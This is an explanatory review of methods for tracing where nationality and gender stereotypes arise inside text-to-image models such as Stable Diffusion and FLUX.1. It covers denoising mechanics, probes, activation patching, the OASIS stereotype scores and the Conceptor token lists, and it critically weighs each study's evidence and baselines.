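# Where stereotypes originate inside text-to-image models: finding the attributes a model associates with a concept

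## How a prompt becomes an image, and what "origin" can mean

A text-to-image model is a neural network that turns a written description, the prompt, into a picture. Two widely studied families are Stable Diffusion, from Stability AI, and FLUX.1, from Black Forest Labs. Anyone can download their weights, the numbers that training fixes. Their pictures often contain details that the prompt doesn't mention. In *OASIS Uncovers*, Dehdashtian, Sreekumar and Boddeti (2025) gave three such models the prompt "A photo of an Iranian person". The typical result was an older man with a long beard and religious dress, often with a turban, which appeared in 69% of the images from Stable Diffusion 3.

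A picture of a person has to show an age, clothing and a face, but a six-word prompt specifies almost none of these, so the model must fill them in. The question is why it so often fills them in the same way. Here "Iranian" is the *concept*, a beard or a turban is an *attribute*, and the prompt is *neutral* because it mentions neither attribute. An *association* is a learned link that makes an attribute more likely when the prompt names the concept. The attribute is a *stereotype* if people commonly believe it goes with the group and the model shows it more often than it occurs in reality.

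### From caption to picture

Training starts from pairs of images and captions, mostly from the web. Stable Diffusion 1 was trained on parts of LAION-2B, a public collection of such pairs, according to Greenberg (2025), in *Demystifying Flux Architecture*. Developers also alter the data before training. For Stable Diffusion 3, Esser, Kulal and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Rectified Flow Transformers for High-Resolution Image Synthesis*, filtered out sexually explicit images, images with low aesthetic scores and near-duplicates. They also used an equal mix of original captions and captions generated by another model, CogVLM. An association between a nationality and a garment could therefore come from the images, the original captions or CogVLM's captions.

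When a model generates an image, a network called a text encoder first turns the prompt into vectors that guide the image network. FLUX.1 has two text encoders. One is the text half of CLIP, a model trained on images paired with text to place both in a single vector space, and it condenses the whole prompt into one vector. The other is T5, a Google language model trained only on text, which produces a separate vector for each token (a word or piece of a word). Esser and colleagues kept their text encoders frozen, so the image training could not change whatever those encoders already associated with the word "Iranian".

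An image begins as random numbers in a compressed representation called the latent. *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues, 2021) introduced this design, which Stable Diffusion and FLUX.1 follow. One network compresses images into latents and a matching decoder restores them, so the heavy computation runs on the smaller latent. In FLUX.1, the latent for a 512 × 512 image is a 64 × 64 grid with 16 numbers in each cell, about a twelfth as many numbers as the pixels hold. A random seed determines the noise that first fills this grid. The image network then updates the grid over a series of denoising steps, perhaps four, perhaps 50, and the decoder turns the final latent into pixels in one pass. By fixing the seed, an experimenter can change one word or one internal value and see what difference it makes.

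### The path from noise to image

Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX.1 use a form of training known as flow matching. It takes the latent of a training image, x₀, and a sample of random noise, ε, and draws a straight line between them:

zₜ = (1 − t) x₀ + t ε

At t = 0 the latent zₜ is the clean image and at t = 1 it is pure noise. The velocity is the rate of change along this line:

v = dzₜ/dt = ε − x₀

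The network receives zₜ, the time t and the encoded caption c, and training minimizes the squared distance between its predicted velocity and ε − x₀. To make a picture, the sampling program starts from noise at t = 1 and moves the latent a small step at a time against the predicted velocity until t = 0. *FAIRFLOW* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) puts the noise at t = 0 in its formulas, but points out that working code usually runs the other way. Step numbers are safer to compare between papers than values of t, since generation always begins with the noisiest latent. Stable Diffusion 1 predicts the added noise rather than a velocity, but the loop is otherwise similar.

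The model makes its first prediction at t = 1, when the latent contains no information about any picture. The prediction with the smallest squared error therefore points toward the average of the training images, as Esser and colleagues note. With a caption, it points toward the average of the images that fit the caption. If nine in ten of those images show a beard, the best first prediction is a blurred face with a beard, even in a run that will end with a clean-shaven man.

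Most systems also strengthen the prompt's influence through *guidance*. In the version that Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, introduced, training blanks out the caption for a random share of the examples, so that one network can predict both with and without a prompt. Generation then combines the two predictions, here written for velocity:

ṽ = (1 + w) v(zₜ, t, c) − w v(zₜ, t)

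With w = 0 this is the ordinary prediction. A larger w pushes the latent away from what the network would produce with no prompt. The pictures then match the prompt better and look better individually, but they vary less.

That loss of variety can exaggerate stereotypes. Suppose that beards appear in 60% of the images captioned with some nationality and in 20% of all images. In the idealized version of the method, guidance multiplies each kind of image's share under the caption by the ratio of that share to its overall share, raised to the power w. For w = 1, bearded images get a weight of 0.6 × (0.6/0.2) = 1.8 and the others get 0.4 × (0.4/0.8) = 0.2, so the share with beards rises from 60% to 90%. Ho and Salimans stress that a real network's predictions need not correspond to any such exact formula, so the calculation is a guide to the direction of the effect but not its size. By default,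 FLUX.1-dev runs without the second, promptless prediction, and its network takes the guidance strength as an additional numerical input.

### Where text meets image

Words influence the picture through *attention*, an operation in which each token gathers information from other tokens. (The latent, too, enters a transformer as tokens, one per small patch.) Every token that gathers information supplies a query, and every token that offers it supplies a key and a value. With these stacked into matrices Q, K and V, the operation is

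softmax(QKᵀ/√d) V

where d is the length of a key. Each query is compared with every key, the softmax turns the scores into weights that sum to one, and the output is a weighted average of the values.

In *self-attention*, the queries, keys and values all come from the same sequence, so information can pass between image patches, for example. In *cross-attention*, the queries come from the image and the keys and values from the text, so a patch near the top of a head can take information from the vector for "Iranian". *Joint attention* puts text and image tokens into one sequence, in which every token can take information from every other.

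Stable Diffusion 1 and 2 use a U-Net, a convolutional network that shrinks the latent in stages and then enlarges it again. Its cross-attention layers pass information from the text to the image but not back, so the text vectors stay the same from the first layer to the last. Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX.1 instead use a diffusion transformer with joint attention, which updates the text vectors as well as the image vectors in each block. FLUX.1 has 19 "double-stream" blocks, which keep separate weights for text and image and connect them only through joint attention, followed by 38 "single-stream" blocks that process text and image together (Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov, 2026, *DifFRACT*).

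This makes a stereotype's origin harder to find. With a U-Net, a researcher can treat the encoded prompt as a fixed input and examine what it already contains. In FLUX.1, that is possible only before the first block. After that block, the vector at the position of "Iranian" may include information from the partly denoised image.

### Instruments

Researchers use CLIP to measure images as well as to encode text. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained it on 400 million image-text pairs from the internet. Training raised the cosine similarity between each image and its own text (the cosine of the angle between their vectors) and lowered it for mismatched pairs. To check an image for a beard, researchers compare it with descriptions of a bearded person and a beardless one and choose the closer match. This saves effort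 because it requires no training on images labeled for beards. But CLIP learned from captioned web images too, so it may share the associations under study. Dehdashtian and colleagues took their measurements with a version trained on LAION-2B, which also supplied training data for Stable Diffusion 1.

Other tools work on *activations*, the numbers that a layer produces while the model runs. A *linear probe* is a classifier trained to predict a label, such as "has a beard", from a weighted sum of a layer's activations. If the probe is highly accurate on examples it wasn't trained on, the label can be read from that layer.

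A probe needs a label chosen in advance. A *sparse autoencoder* does not. It rewrites an activation vector h as a much longer list of feature values z, nearly all of them zero, and then rebuilds h from that list. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, give the standard training objective as the average of

‖h − D(z)‖² + λ‖z‖₁, with z = E(h)

where E and D are the encoder and decoder, the first term penalizes bad reconstruction, and the second penalizes using many features at once. People then interpret a feature by looking at the inputs that activate it most. Shabalin, Kharlapenko and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Large Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Dictionary Learning*, applied the technique to FLUX.1 and could steer its images by adding features to the activations. The features are not a unique inventory of what a model contains, though. Barez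 and colleagues list instability between random seeds among the known failures, along with duplicated features and general features that fail to fire because a more specific one has absorbed them.

*Activation patching* copies an activation from one run of a model into another. The researcher picks two prompts that differ in one respect, runs the first and saves its activations, then runs the second twice, once unchanged and once with one activation replaced by its saved counterpart. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, give a language-model example with the prompts "The Louvre is in" and "The Colosseum is in". If copying an activation from the Louvre run into the Colosseum run moves the answer from Rome toward Paris, that activation carries information about the landmark. For images, the two prompts might name the same profession but different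 genders, with the same seed for both.

If patching an activation from a run that shows a behavior into a run that lacks it produces the behavior, the activation was sufficient for the behavior in that setting. If patching in the other direction removes the behavior, the activation was necessary. Heimersheim and Nanda show that neither implies the other, because a network may need two parts at once or may have a spare part that takes over. They also warn that patching finds only what differs between the two prompts. Comparing "male nurse" with "female nurse" shows where an explicit gender word takes effect, but it takes a separate argument to show that the same place determines the gender when the prompt says only "nurse".

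### Three questions in one

A stereotype's origin can mean the **data**, which are the images and captions that taught the model to connect the concept with the attribute. It can also mean the **component** where that connection is located, whether the text encoder or particular layers of the image network. Or it can mean the **time**, which is the denoising step at which the attribute appears in the image.

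Answering one of these questions leaves the others largely open. If the turban is visible in the model's prediction from the first step, the text encoder might have put it there by giving "Iranian" a vector close to that for "cleric", or the image network might have learned from its own training images to draw a turban in response to a neutral vector. Chen and colleagues make the same distinction, between the text side and the visual side. The association was learned from the encoder's training set in the first case and from the image network's in the second. So the turban's early appearance doesn't show that the text encoder is responsible, and counting turbans in the image-caption pairs doesn't show which part of the model learned the association.

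The part of the model that matters most for an attribute at step 1 may also differ from the part that maintains it at the end. Mazur and colleagues traced how features in FLUX.1 depend on earlier ones and found that the prompt mainly drives the computation in early steps, while the image mainly drives it in later ones.

### Observing and intervening

Methods also differ in whether they observe that an association is present or intervene on it to see what changes. Counting beards, training a probe and reading off a feature's activity are observations, while patching an activation and suppressing a feature are interventions.

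The first kind of evidence does not establish a cause, as an invented example shows. In a set of 100 generated portraits of men, 45 of the 50 men with turbans have beards, compared with 5 of the 50 without. If one layer represents turbans but not beards, a probe trained on that layer to detect beards will detect turbans instead, and it will be right for 90 of the 100 portraits. That accuracy does not show that the layer produces the beards. If another part of the network produces them, erasing what the probe found would remove the turbans and leave the beards unchanged.

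A probe can score above chance on a concept that the model's internal representation does not contain. *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (2022) shows this in an experiment with synthetic text. When the absent concept was uncorrelated with a feature that was present, the probe's accuracy was about 50%, which is chance, and it rose as the correlation grew. Even when a probe detects the right concept, it does not show whether the model uses that information, which Belinkov (2021) identifies in *Probing Classifiers* as a main limitation of the method. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) advises treating probes as a source of hypotheses and testing those hypotheses by intervention.

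What a study can observe or change depends on what its authors have access to.

| Access | Observation | Intervention |
|---|---|---|
| Images only, for example through a public service | Count how often an attribute appears for a neutral prompt | Reword the prompt and count again |
| Model weights | Train probes or sparse autoencoders; inspect attention and unfinished latents | Patch activations; scale features up or down; edit the encoded prompt |
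| Training data | Count how often the concept and the attribute occur together | Retrain on altered data and compare the results |

Retraining is the most direct way to test a claim about data, but for a large model it is also by far the most expensive. With FLUX.1, researchers cannot even count what is in the training data, because the weights are public but, as Greenberg notes, the developers have not disclosed the training set. Researchers can look for the layers and steps at which the model's turbans arise, but to study the role of captions and photographs they have to use models whose data are known, such as Stable Diffusion 1.

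## Measuring a stereotype before tracing it: three nationalities in three models

Before researchers look for the source of the turbans in a model's images, they need to know whether it draws too many, which requires a reference rate. A common reference is equality, which treats a set of images as unbiased if half of them show the attribute. Dehdashtian and colleagues argue that this reference is wrong for stereotypes. By their figures, 0.2% of Iranians wear a turban, so a model that put one on every second Iranian would pass the equality test. The test also ignores the direction of a bias. A model that draws mostly female doctors fails it, but that bias runs against the common stereotype that doctors are men.

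Their toolbox, OASIS, takes the real world as the reference and looks only for excess. The stereotype score is

Ψ = max(0, P(A | D, C) − P*(A | C))

where C is the concept, A the attribute and D the set of generated images. P(A | D, C) is the attribute's share in those images and P*(A | C) is its share in reality. A turban in 69% of the images gives 69 − 0.2 = 68.8 points. If the attribute is rarer in the images than in reality, the score is zero, however large the shortfall. (OASIS also has two methods for studying origins: StOP, which searches for prompts, and SPI, which follows an attribute through the denoising steps.)

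The researchers used ChatGPT to list the attributes to check. They told it that they were generating portraits of various nationalities and asked for at least 15 potential stereotypes, each with one sentence describing its presence and another describing its absence. One suggestion for "a Tunisian person" was the chechia, a traditional hat. For each attribute, CLIP then labels each image with whichever of the two sentences matches it better.

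On CelebA, a collection of more than 200,000 labeled photographs of celebrities, CLIP was right about gender 99% of the time, hats 96%, mustaches 95% and beards 83%. The 17% error rate for beards makes small differences in beard frequency meaningless, but it can't explain gaps of around 50 points or more. The researchers did not report a similar check for turbans or sombreros.

### What the models draw

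Dehdashtian and colleagues generated 2,000 images per nationality with each of Stable Diffusion 2, Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX.1-dev. The comparison between models is slightly uneven because Stable Diffusion 2 received a random choice of four prompt wordings and the others received only one. The table gives the percentage of images with each attribute for nine of the fifteen published combinations.

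| Nationality and attribute | Assumed real share | Stable Diffusion 2 | Stable Diffusion 3 | FLUX.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iranian: man | 50 | 98 | 99.8 | 83.6 |
| Iranian: turban | 0.2 | 27.3 | 69 | 38.2 |
| Iranian: beard | 34 | 96.6 | 99.7 | 83.5 |
| Indian: man | 51 | 78.5 | 78.1 | 31.6 |
| Indian: tilak or bindi (forehead mark) | 50 | 61.7 | 59.3 | 86.7 |
| Mexican: man | 48 | 95.1 | 85 | 50.1 |
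| Mexican: mustache | 25 | 77.8 | 34.1 | 84.7 |
| Mexican: sombrero | 50 | 56.6 | 17.6 | 58.6 |
| Mexican: embroidered clothing | 50 | 82.6 | 45.9 | 94.2 |

They conclude that scores are generally lower in the newer models, with exceptions. One large exception is Iranians, whose average score over the five published attributes rises from 47 points in Stable Diffusion 2 to 55 in Stable Diffusion 3, then falls to 31 in FLUX.1. The directional score also leaves out some bias. Fewer than a third of the Indians FLUX.1 generates are men, a bias of almost 20 points, but the score for "man" is zero.

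The attributes also overlap. If 34% of Iranians have beards, roughly 68% of Iranian men do. FLUX.1 draws men in 83.6% of its images, so at that rate about 57% of its images would show beards, but 83.5% do. Of the 49.5-point excess over 34%, about 23 points come from drawing too many men and 27 from giving too many of the men beards. A researcher looking for the origin of the beards could therefore find what makes the model draw too many men instead.

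A smaller experiment measured the share of men in images of doctors. For "doctor" it was 93% in Stable Diffusion 2, 78% in Stable Diffusion 3 and 93% in FLUX.1. In the same order, the shares were 97%, 98% and 100% for "Indian doctor", and 98%, 100% and 100% for "Iranian doctor". Dehdashtian and colleagues suspect that the developers of Stable Diffusion 3 balanced the training images of doctors, and that this did not carry over to combinations such as "Iranian doctor". The numbers fit that explanation, but testing it would require training versions of the model with and without balancing. The experiment also doesn't include the actual share of men among Iranian doctors, so it shows a shift toward men but not how much of the result is a stereotype.

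A model could get a perfect stereotype score for doctors by drawing the same few men and women over and over. The companion measure, WALS (Weighted Alignment Score), addresses this by measuring how much the images vary along an attribute. It uses singular value decomposition to find the main directions in which the images' CLIP vectors vary. It then subtracts the CLIP vector of "A photo of a woman" from that of "A photo of a man" and measures how well the difference lines up with those directions, giving more weight to directions with more variation. FLUX.1 varied more in hats and turbans than in beards and mustaches, and Stable Diffusion 2 did the opposite. Stable Diffusion 3 tended to produce little variety for all three nationalities, so some of its better stereotype scores came with more uniform pictures. The published formula adds up positive and negative alignments, although the sign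 of a singular vector is arbitrary, so anyone reusing WALS should check how the code handles signs.

### The real-world baseline

The score is only as accurate as P*(A | C), and precise statistics are hard to find for many attributes. When they are missing, Dehdashtian and colleagues treat the attribute as a personal choice and assign it 50%. They therefore assume that half of all Mexicans wear sombreros. They also assume that half of all men have mustaches, which gives a baseline of 25%. Eight of the fifteen published baselines appear to come from this 50% rule.

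The choice of baseline makes a large difference to the score. FLUX.1 puts a sombrero on 58.6% of the Mexicans it draws but scores only 8.6. With a baseline of 1%, which is also a guess but a more plausible one, it scores 57.6. Stable Diffusion 2 goes from 6.6 to 55.6, and Stable Diffusion 3 from 0 to 16.6. The sombrero then becomes one of FLUX.1's strongest stereotypes about Mexicans, close behind the mustache at 59.7. Where the baseline is a guess, the raw percentages are safer to use than the scores.

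Occupations are easier because governments publish statistics on who works in them. *Newer Is Not Fairer* (Gupta and Brown, 2026) compared 8,000 images from four generations of Stable Diffusion with US labor statistics. Women make up 82% of American social workers, but only about a fifth of the social workers in images from Stable Diffusion 2.1 and its successor SDXL. This bias is the opposite of the usual stereotype of the job. An OASIS score would be zero for "woman" and about 60 for "man", so the result would depend on which attribute ChatGPT listed. Official figures can also be ambiguous. Women make up about 29% of "cleaners" if the word means janitors, and 89% if it means maids and housekeepers.

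The baselines also affect a claim about where stereotypes come from. Dehdashtian and colleagues report that stereotype scores fall as a country's number of internet users rises, and suggest that nationalities with a small online presence fare worse because the training data come from the web. They base this on three countries, India (881.3 million users), Mexico (96.8 million) and Iran (78.1 million). Three countries in random order would match this pattern one time in six. FLUX.1's published scores already depart slightly from the pattern, averaging 31.8 for Mexicans and 30.7 for Iranians. With the 1% sombrero baseline, the Mexican average rises to 41.6.

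The number of internet users is also a rough stand-in for what a model saw in training. *Where Do Images Come From?* (Basu, Bahl and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to identify the countries mentioned in captions about 20 common things, such as houses and flags. In three large English-language collections, the United States, Britain and Canada accounted for 48% of the samples, Africa for 3.8% and South America for 1.8%. A country's share correlated strongly with its GDP (0.82). A proper test of the claim would compare shares like these with stereotype scores for many countries.

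### A wider survey with a different yardstick

*ViSAGe* (Jha, Prabhakaran and colleagues, 2024) had already covered 135 nationalities, though only with the older Stable Diffusion 1.4. Its attributes came from SeeGULL, a text collection of stereotypes about nationalities. Annotators agreed that 385 of SeeGULL's 1,994 attributes could be shown in a picture. For each nationality, annotators then marked the attributes they saw in 15 images, using a list with equal numbers of stereotypes of that nationality and random visual attributes.

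Jha and colleagues divided the rate for stereotypes by the rate for random attributes, a comparison that doesn't require census data. On average, the stereotypes were three times as likely to appear as the random attributes. The researchers also generated images from prompts that asked for a stereotypical attribute ("poor" for a Bangladeshi person) or a different one ("rich"). For 121 of the 135 nationalities, the images from the neutral prompt were closer to the stereotypical set than to the other set, as measured by CLIP.

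The ratio was 12.1 for Indians, 2.2 for Mexicans and 1.2 for Iranians, the reverse of the order in OASIS. Neither order deserves much confidence. Annotators saw the Indian stereotypes only slightly more often than the Iranian ones, in 15% of cases compared with 12%. Most of the gap in the ratios comes from the random attributes, which annotators saw in 1% of cases for Indians and 10% for Iranians.

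### Newer models

Audits from 2025 and 2026 show that the problem persists in current systems. For *IMPLICIT-Bench*, Dai, Liu and colleagues (2026) wrote three prompts for each of 1,831 scenes: a neutral one, one that requests the stereotypical attribute and one that requests its opposite. With neutral prompts, the open model Qwen-Image drew the stereotype in 52% of images and the opposite in 5%. These rates don't apply to prompts in general, because the team selected the scenes from a pool of 4,705, keeping those in which Qwen-Image already leaned toward the stereotype. Chance differences between seeds don't fully explain that lean, since on new seeds 61% of a sample of the kept scenes still leaned toward the stereotype, against 9% of the rejected ones.

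Other models had similar defaults in the same scenes. On a scale from 0 to 5, the average stereotype rating was 3.2 for Stable Diffusion 3, 3.2 for Google's Nano Banana 2 and 3.5 for OpenAI's GPT Image 2, which matched the prompt in 99.6% of its images. So a model can follow prompts very well and still use stereotypes to fill in details the prompt leaves out. But the benchmark is of little use for nationality, because the judging model could not assign 86% of the neutral images to either side of the contrast.

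In *Text-to-Image Models and Their Representation of People from Different Nationalities*, Alsudais (2025) tested DALL-E 3 and Nano Banana Pro on 206 nationalities, using prompts for everyday activities such as cooking, jogging and playing soccer. People wore traditional clothing in 28.4% of the images, and disproportionately often for nationalities from the Middle East, North Africa and sub-Saharan Africa. When the prompt named the country, CLIP and two other models rated images with traditional clothing as better matches than the other images. This advantage shrank or reversed when the country's name was removed. This may be a problem for OASIS, because some of its descriptions name the nationality, as in "traditional Tunisian clothing".

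If a model shows people in traditional dress even when they are playing soccer or jogging, this suggests that its association between nationality and dress overrides the rest of the prompt. Ghosh, Gautam and colleagues (2025), in *Documenting Patterns of Exoticism of Marginalized Populations within Text-to-Image Generators*, measured this by comparing Stable Diffusion's images of a person from a given country with its images of such a person doing an activity. The average CLIP similarity between the two sets was 0.74 for 13 countries in the "Global South" and 0.40 for the United States, Britain and Australia. Mexicans were shown in sombreros even when hiking, cooking and playing soccer.

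The pattern is similar for occupations. In *ContextBias*, Kolli, Emami and colleagues (2026) placed 92 occupations in related and unrelated settings and generated 66,240 images with four models, including FLUX.1. Dancers were women in 98–100% of the images and mechanics were men in 94–100%, with little change between settings. The main reported result is that attributes become more concentrated in unrelated settings. This holds when the researchers pool all occupations (0.452 to 0.499 on a scale from 0 to 1), but the average within each occupation falls from 0.724 to 0.694. A concentrated attribute also isn't necessarily a stereotype, because some attributes, such as a welder's gloves, are a real part of the job.

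Measured bias also varies with the format of the picture. *Investigating Social Bias in Narrative Image Generation* (2026) reports that Nano Banana 2's bias score was 17.4 percentage points higher for storyboards than for photos, and 27.5 points higher for comics. FLUX.1-dev scored near zero throughout, largely because it followed the instructions poorly, so a low score does not always mean a weak association.

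Stereotypes also affect pictures without people. In *When Cars Have Stereotypes*, Choi, Lee and colleagues (2025) asked five models for images of objects such as a "car for women" or a "laptop for men". In 26.6% of the combinations of model, object and group, all 20 images shared an attribute value, such as rose gold for women's laptops. The paper has no baseline for what women actually prefer, but 20 out of 20 would be hard to justify whatever the baseline was. Prompts meant to reduce the bias made the groups more alike but made the images within each group more uniform, which is the trade-off that WALS is supposed to detect.

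For commercial systems, these output counts can't show that the image model is responsible, because many such systems first pass the user's prompt through a language model that rewrites it. Urman, Lichtenegger and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Revision as a Source of Cultural Bias in Text-to-Image Systems*, collected the rewritten prompts from DALL-E 3, Imagen 4 and GPT-Image-1.5, and found that the additions for Mexico included "sombrero", "mariachi" and "cactus". For four English-speaking contexts, they then gave the original prompts and GPT-Image-1.5's rewritten versions to two open models that have no rewriting step. Kangaroos became typical of the Australian images only with the rewritten prompts. For India, the open models added bindis and dhotis (wrapped garments) even with the original prompts, so that association was in the models themselves. A study that runs FLUX.1 or Stable Diffusion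 from the public weights can leave out the rewriting step, and any turbans that still appear must come from the text encoder or the image network.

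## Using the denoising loss to find associations: Conceptor and typicality

OASIS can score only the attributes that ChatGPT listed and that CLIP can recognize in the images. Other researchers have looked for associations using the error that the text-to-image model itself is trained to minimize.

For Stable Diffusion 1 and 2, this *denoising loss* is the squared gap between the random noise ε in a noisy image and the network's estimate of that noise, ε_θ:

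L(x₀, c) = E ‖ε − ε_θ(zₜ, t, c)‖²

where E is the average over random noise and random steps t. Training changes the weights to lower this number. A researcher can instead keep the weights fixed and change the text. Take a photograph of a man in a turban, add noise, and let the network estimate the noise twice, with the prompts "a photo of a person" and "a photo of an Iranian person". If the error is lower with the second prompt, the word "Iranian" helped the model predict what is in the picture.

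Kong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretable Diffusion via Information Decomposition*, gave this improvement an exact meaning. For an ideal denoiser ε̂,

log p(x | c) − log p(x) = ½ ∫ E[‖ε − ε̂(x_α)‖² − ‖ε − ε̂(x_α, c)‖²] dα

where x_α is the image x at noise level α, the logarithm of the signal-to-noise ratio. The left side is the logarithm of the factor by which the caption raises the probability of the image. Real networks only approximate an ideal denoiser, so their losses give an estimate.

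Subtracting the loss without text is essential when comparing different images, because some, such as a picture of a plain sky, are easy to denoise whatever the prompt. Krojer, Poole-Dayan and colleagues (2023) used Stable Diffusion to pick which of ten similar photographs matched a caption in *Are Diffusion Models Vision-And-Language Reasoners?* Choosing the photograph with the lowest loss was right 11.1% of the time, barely better than chance, while choosing the one whose loss fell most when the caption was added was right 61.5% of the time.

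### Conceptor: a concept as a weighted list of words

Conceptor uses the denoising loss to find words that could stand in for a concept. Chefer, Lang and colleagues (2024) applied it mainly to Stable Diffusion 2.1 in *The Hidden Language of Diffusion Models*. The paper's first version dates from June 2023, which is early for this field.

To analyze "nurse", they first generate 100 images of nurses. The text encoder has a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, including celebrities, emojis and video games. Each token has an *embedding*, a fixed vector wᵢ that the encoder looks up before it does anything else. A small two-layer network f turns each embedding into a coefficient:

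αᵢ = f(wᵢ) = σ(W₂ σ(W₁ wᵢ))

W₁ and W₂ are the matrices to be learned. The function σ replaces negative numbers with zero, so no token can have a negative coefficient. The weighted sum of all N embeddings is a *pseudo-token*, a vector that can take the place of a word in a prompt:

w*_N = Σ f(wᵢ) wᵢ

The researchers then add noise to the nurse images and have Stable Diffusion estimate the noise from the prompt "a photo of a [pseudo-token]". Training adjusts only f to lower the denoising loss. The coefficient for "hospital" rises if giving the word more weight makes the nurse images easier to denoise.

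To get a short list, they also form w*, the same sum restricted to the 50 tokens with the largest coefficients. A second term in the loss keeps w* pointing in nearly the same direction as the full sum:

L = L_reconstruction + 0.001 × (1 − cos(w*, w*_N))

After at most 500 training steps, the top 50 tokens and their coefficients are the result.

Conceptor first shortens the vocabulary to the 5,000 tokens that CLIP rates closest to the average training image. It also uses CLIP similarity to decide which training step to keep. Conceptor therefore depends on CLIP more than its loss function suggests, and a word that CLIP doesn't connect with the images can't appear in the list.

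### How good the lists are

Chefer and colleagues tested the method on 188 concepts: 28 professions, 10 emotions, 10 actions, 30 elaborate prompts and 110 mostly everyday words. None was a nationality. For each concept, they generated images with the original word and with the pseudo-token, using the same seeds. The average CLIP similarity between the paired images was 86.2 out of 100.

One baseline was PEZ, from *Hard Prompts Made Easy* (Wen and colleagues, 2023), which searches for a prompt made of real tokens. It replaces each of a set of adjustable vectors with the nearest real token embedding to compute the loss, then uses the gradient to update the original vectors. PEZ reached a similarity of 79.1, but its prompts are hard to read. For "rapper" it produced "marin, prodigy, sturridge, noneeminem", while Conceptor's list included "Tupac", "Drake", "hood" and "hat". A caption from the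 image-captioning model BLIP-2 scored 78.7.

In a user study with eight concepts, people saw six images and chose which of three descriptions best captured all their features. They chose Conceptor's description in 70% of 160 answers, the BLIP-2 caption in 26.9% and PEZ's description in 3.1%. The study tests whether the words describe the pictures, but it can't show whether the model uses them to represent the concept. Asking for "all" the features also probably favors a long list over a single caption.

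The lists are fairly stable. The researchers repeated the procedure with two new sets of images and new starting weights, and on average the top ten tokens matched the original run 80% of the time for concrete concepts and 72% for abstract ones. These are averages of pairwise comparisons, so the share of tokens that appear in all three runs may be lower.

Agreement is weaker further down the list. For concrete concepts, about 17.7 of the top 25 tokens and 29 of the top 50 matched. That leaves at most 11.3 matches for the 25 tokens in the lower half of the original list, so fewer than half of those came up again among the top 50. This matters because Chefer and colleagues don't give the ranks of the tokens they single out as biased.

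| Concept | Tokens singled out as biased | Images shown with these tokens reduced? |
|---|---|---|
| Secretary | wife, hostess, womens, girl, ladies | Yes |
| Nurse | woman, women, wife, mother | Yes |
| Professor | men | Yes |
| Opera singer | obese, overweight, fat | Yes |
| Pastor | Nigerian, gospel | No |
| Journalist | refugee, jews | No |
| Drinking | millennials, blonde | No |

These are selected examples, and "secretary" and "opera singer" are not among the 188 test concepts. The researchers don't report how often such tokens appear overall. The lists also have no real-world baseline. Most nurses are women, so "woman" in the list for "nurse" doesn't by itself show that the model exaggerates.

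### Removing a token

The list becomes more informative when the researchers change it and generate again. To test token j, they leave it out of the sum,

w*₋ⱼ = Σ_{i≠j} αᵢ wᵢ

and generate the image again from the same seed. If the CLIP similarity between the old and new images is above 95, they discard the token and move on to the next, until no more can go. The tokens left are those that this particular image needs. One image of a snake came down to "twisted" and "gecko".

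For "painter", 67 of 100 images still had at least one famous artist in their lists. In one of these images, removing "Monet" made the painting disappear, although the original prompt contained no artist's name.

The researchers can also turn a token's coefficient up or down. For "professor", changing the coefficient of "nerdy" affected baldness, glasses, the suit and the library in the background. For "nurse", lowering the coefficients of "woman", "women", "wife" and "mother" changed the apparent gender in some images while keeping other features. They showed this on eight seeds per concept and did not count men and women in a larger sample.

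These interventions are better evidence than the list alone, but they change the pseudo-token, which isn't a copy of the word "nurse". On new images of the concepts, the pseudo-token gave a lower denoising loss than the original words did, which is possible because it was trained to fit the concepts' images, including their style. If images of painters contain Impressionist canvases, "Monet" will help to denoise them however the model came to draw them. The removal test shows that "Monet" matters within the pseudo-token. The word "painter" plausibly relies on Monet inside the model too, but the test doesn't establish this.

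In a rerun on Stable Diffusion 1.4, which has a different text encoder, the list for "president" again featured American presidents. But the ten tokens published for "painter" were words such as "watercolor", "canvas" and "brush" and included no artists, which gives some reason for caution.

### Tokens with no visible effect

Chefer and colleagues present the link between "journalist" and "jews" as a bias that Conceptor can find even though it isn't necessarily visible in the images. If they are right, Conceptor finds associations that can't be found by counting attributes in the images. But there is a more mundane explanation for the link.

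A token's coefficient depends only on its embedding. For any two tokens with embeddings w and w′,

|f(w) − f(w′)| ≤ ‖W₂‖ ‖W₁‖ ‖w − w′‖

where ‖W‖ is the largest factor by which a matrix can stretch a vector. Tokens with very similar embeddings therefore get similar coefficients unless the matrices are large. The loss also gives f little reason to separate them, since moving some weight from one to the other hardly changes the pseudo-token. Suppose, as an invented example, that "migrant" helps to denoise journalist images because many of them show crowds. "Refugee" might then get a high coefficient simply because its embedding is nearby.

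There is also no unique answer, because Stable Diffusion 2.1's embeddings have only 1,024 dimensions and even the reduced vocabulary of 5,000 tokens can form nearly the same vector in many ways. Chefer and colleagues acknowledge that the lists are stable because of the small network and the sparsity term. Repeated runs share both, as well as the embeddings, so a side effect of similar embeddings could recur as reliably as a real association.

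When the researchers dropped the network and learned each coefficient separately for the professions, the similarity to the original images fell from 87.0 to 78.0. The network therefore helps the method work, though it may also create spurious tokens.

A token's meaning can also change in the mixture. The token "link" produces the video game character Link on its own, but in the list for "bridge" it adds a solid span between the two sides. So "jews" may not stand for Jewish people when it is mixed with 49 other tokens.

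If removing the token changed nothing, the association could still be real, because a neighboring token such as "jewish" might compensate. A better test would bypass the coefficients by taking many images generated from "a photo of a journalist" and comparing the denoising loss for "a photo of a Jewish journalist" with the loss for other religions. Repeating this for other professions would account for general differences between the words. A lower loss for "Jewish" that was specific to journalists would support the claim. Without such a result, "refugee" and "jews" are leads to follow up, with weaker support than "woman" for "nurse", where the researchers at least showed a change in the images.

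### Typicality: where in the picture a label helps

Conceptor produces words but doesn't show where in an image they apply. Siglidis, Holynski and colleagues (2024), in *Diffusion Models as Data Mining Tools*, work in the other direction. They start with labeled photographs and look for the regions that the label makes easier to denoise. They call the improvement *typicality*:

T(x | c) = E[‖ε − ε_θ(zₜ, t, ∅)‖² − ‖ε − ε_θ(zₜ, t, c)‖²]

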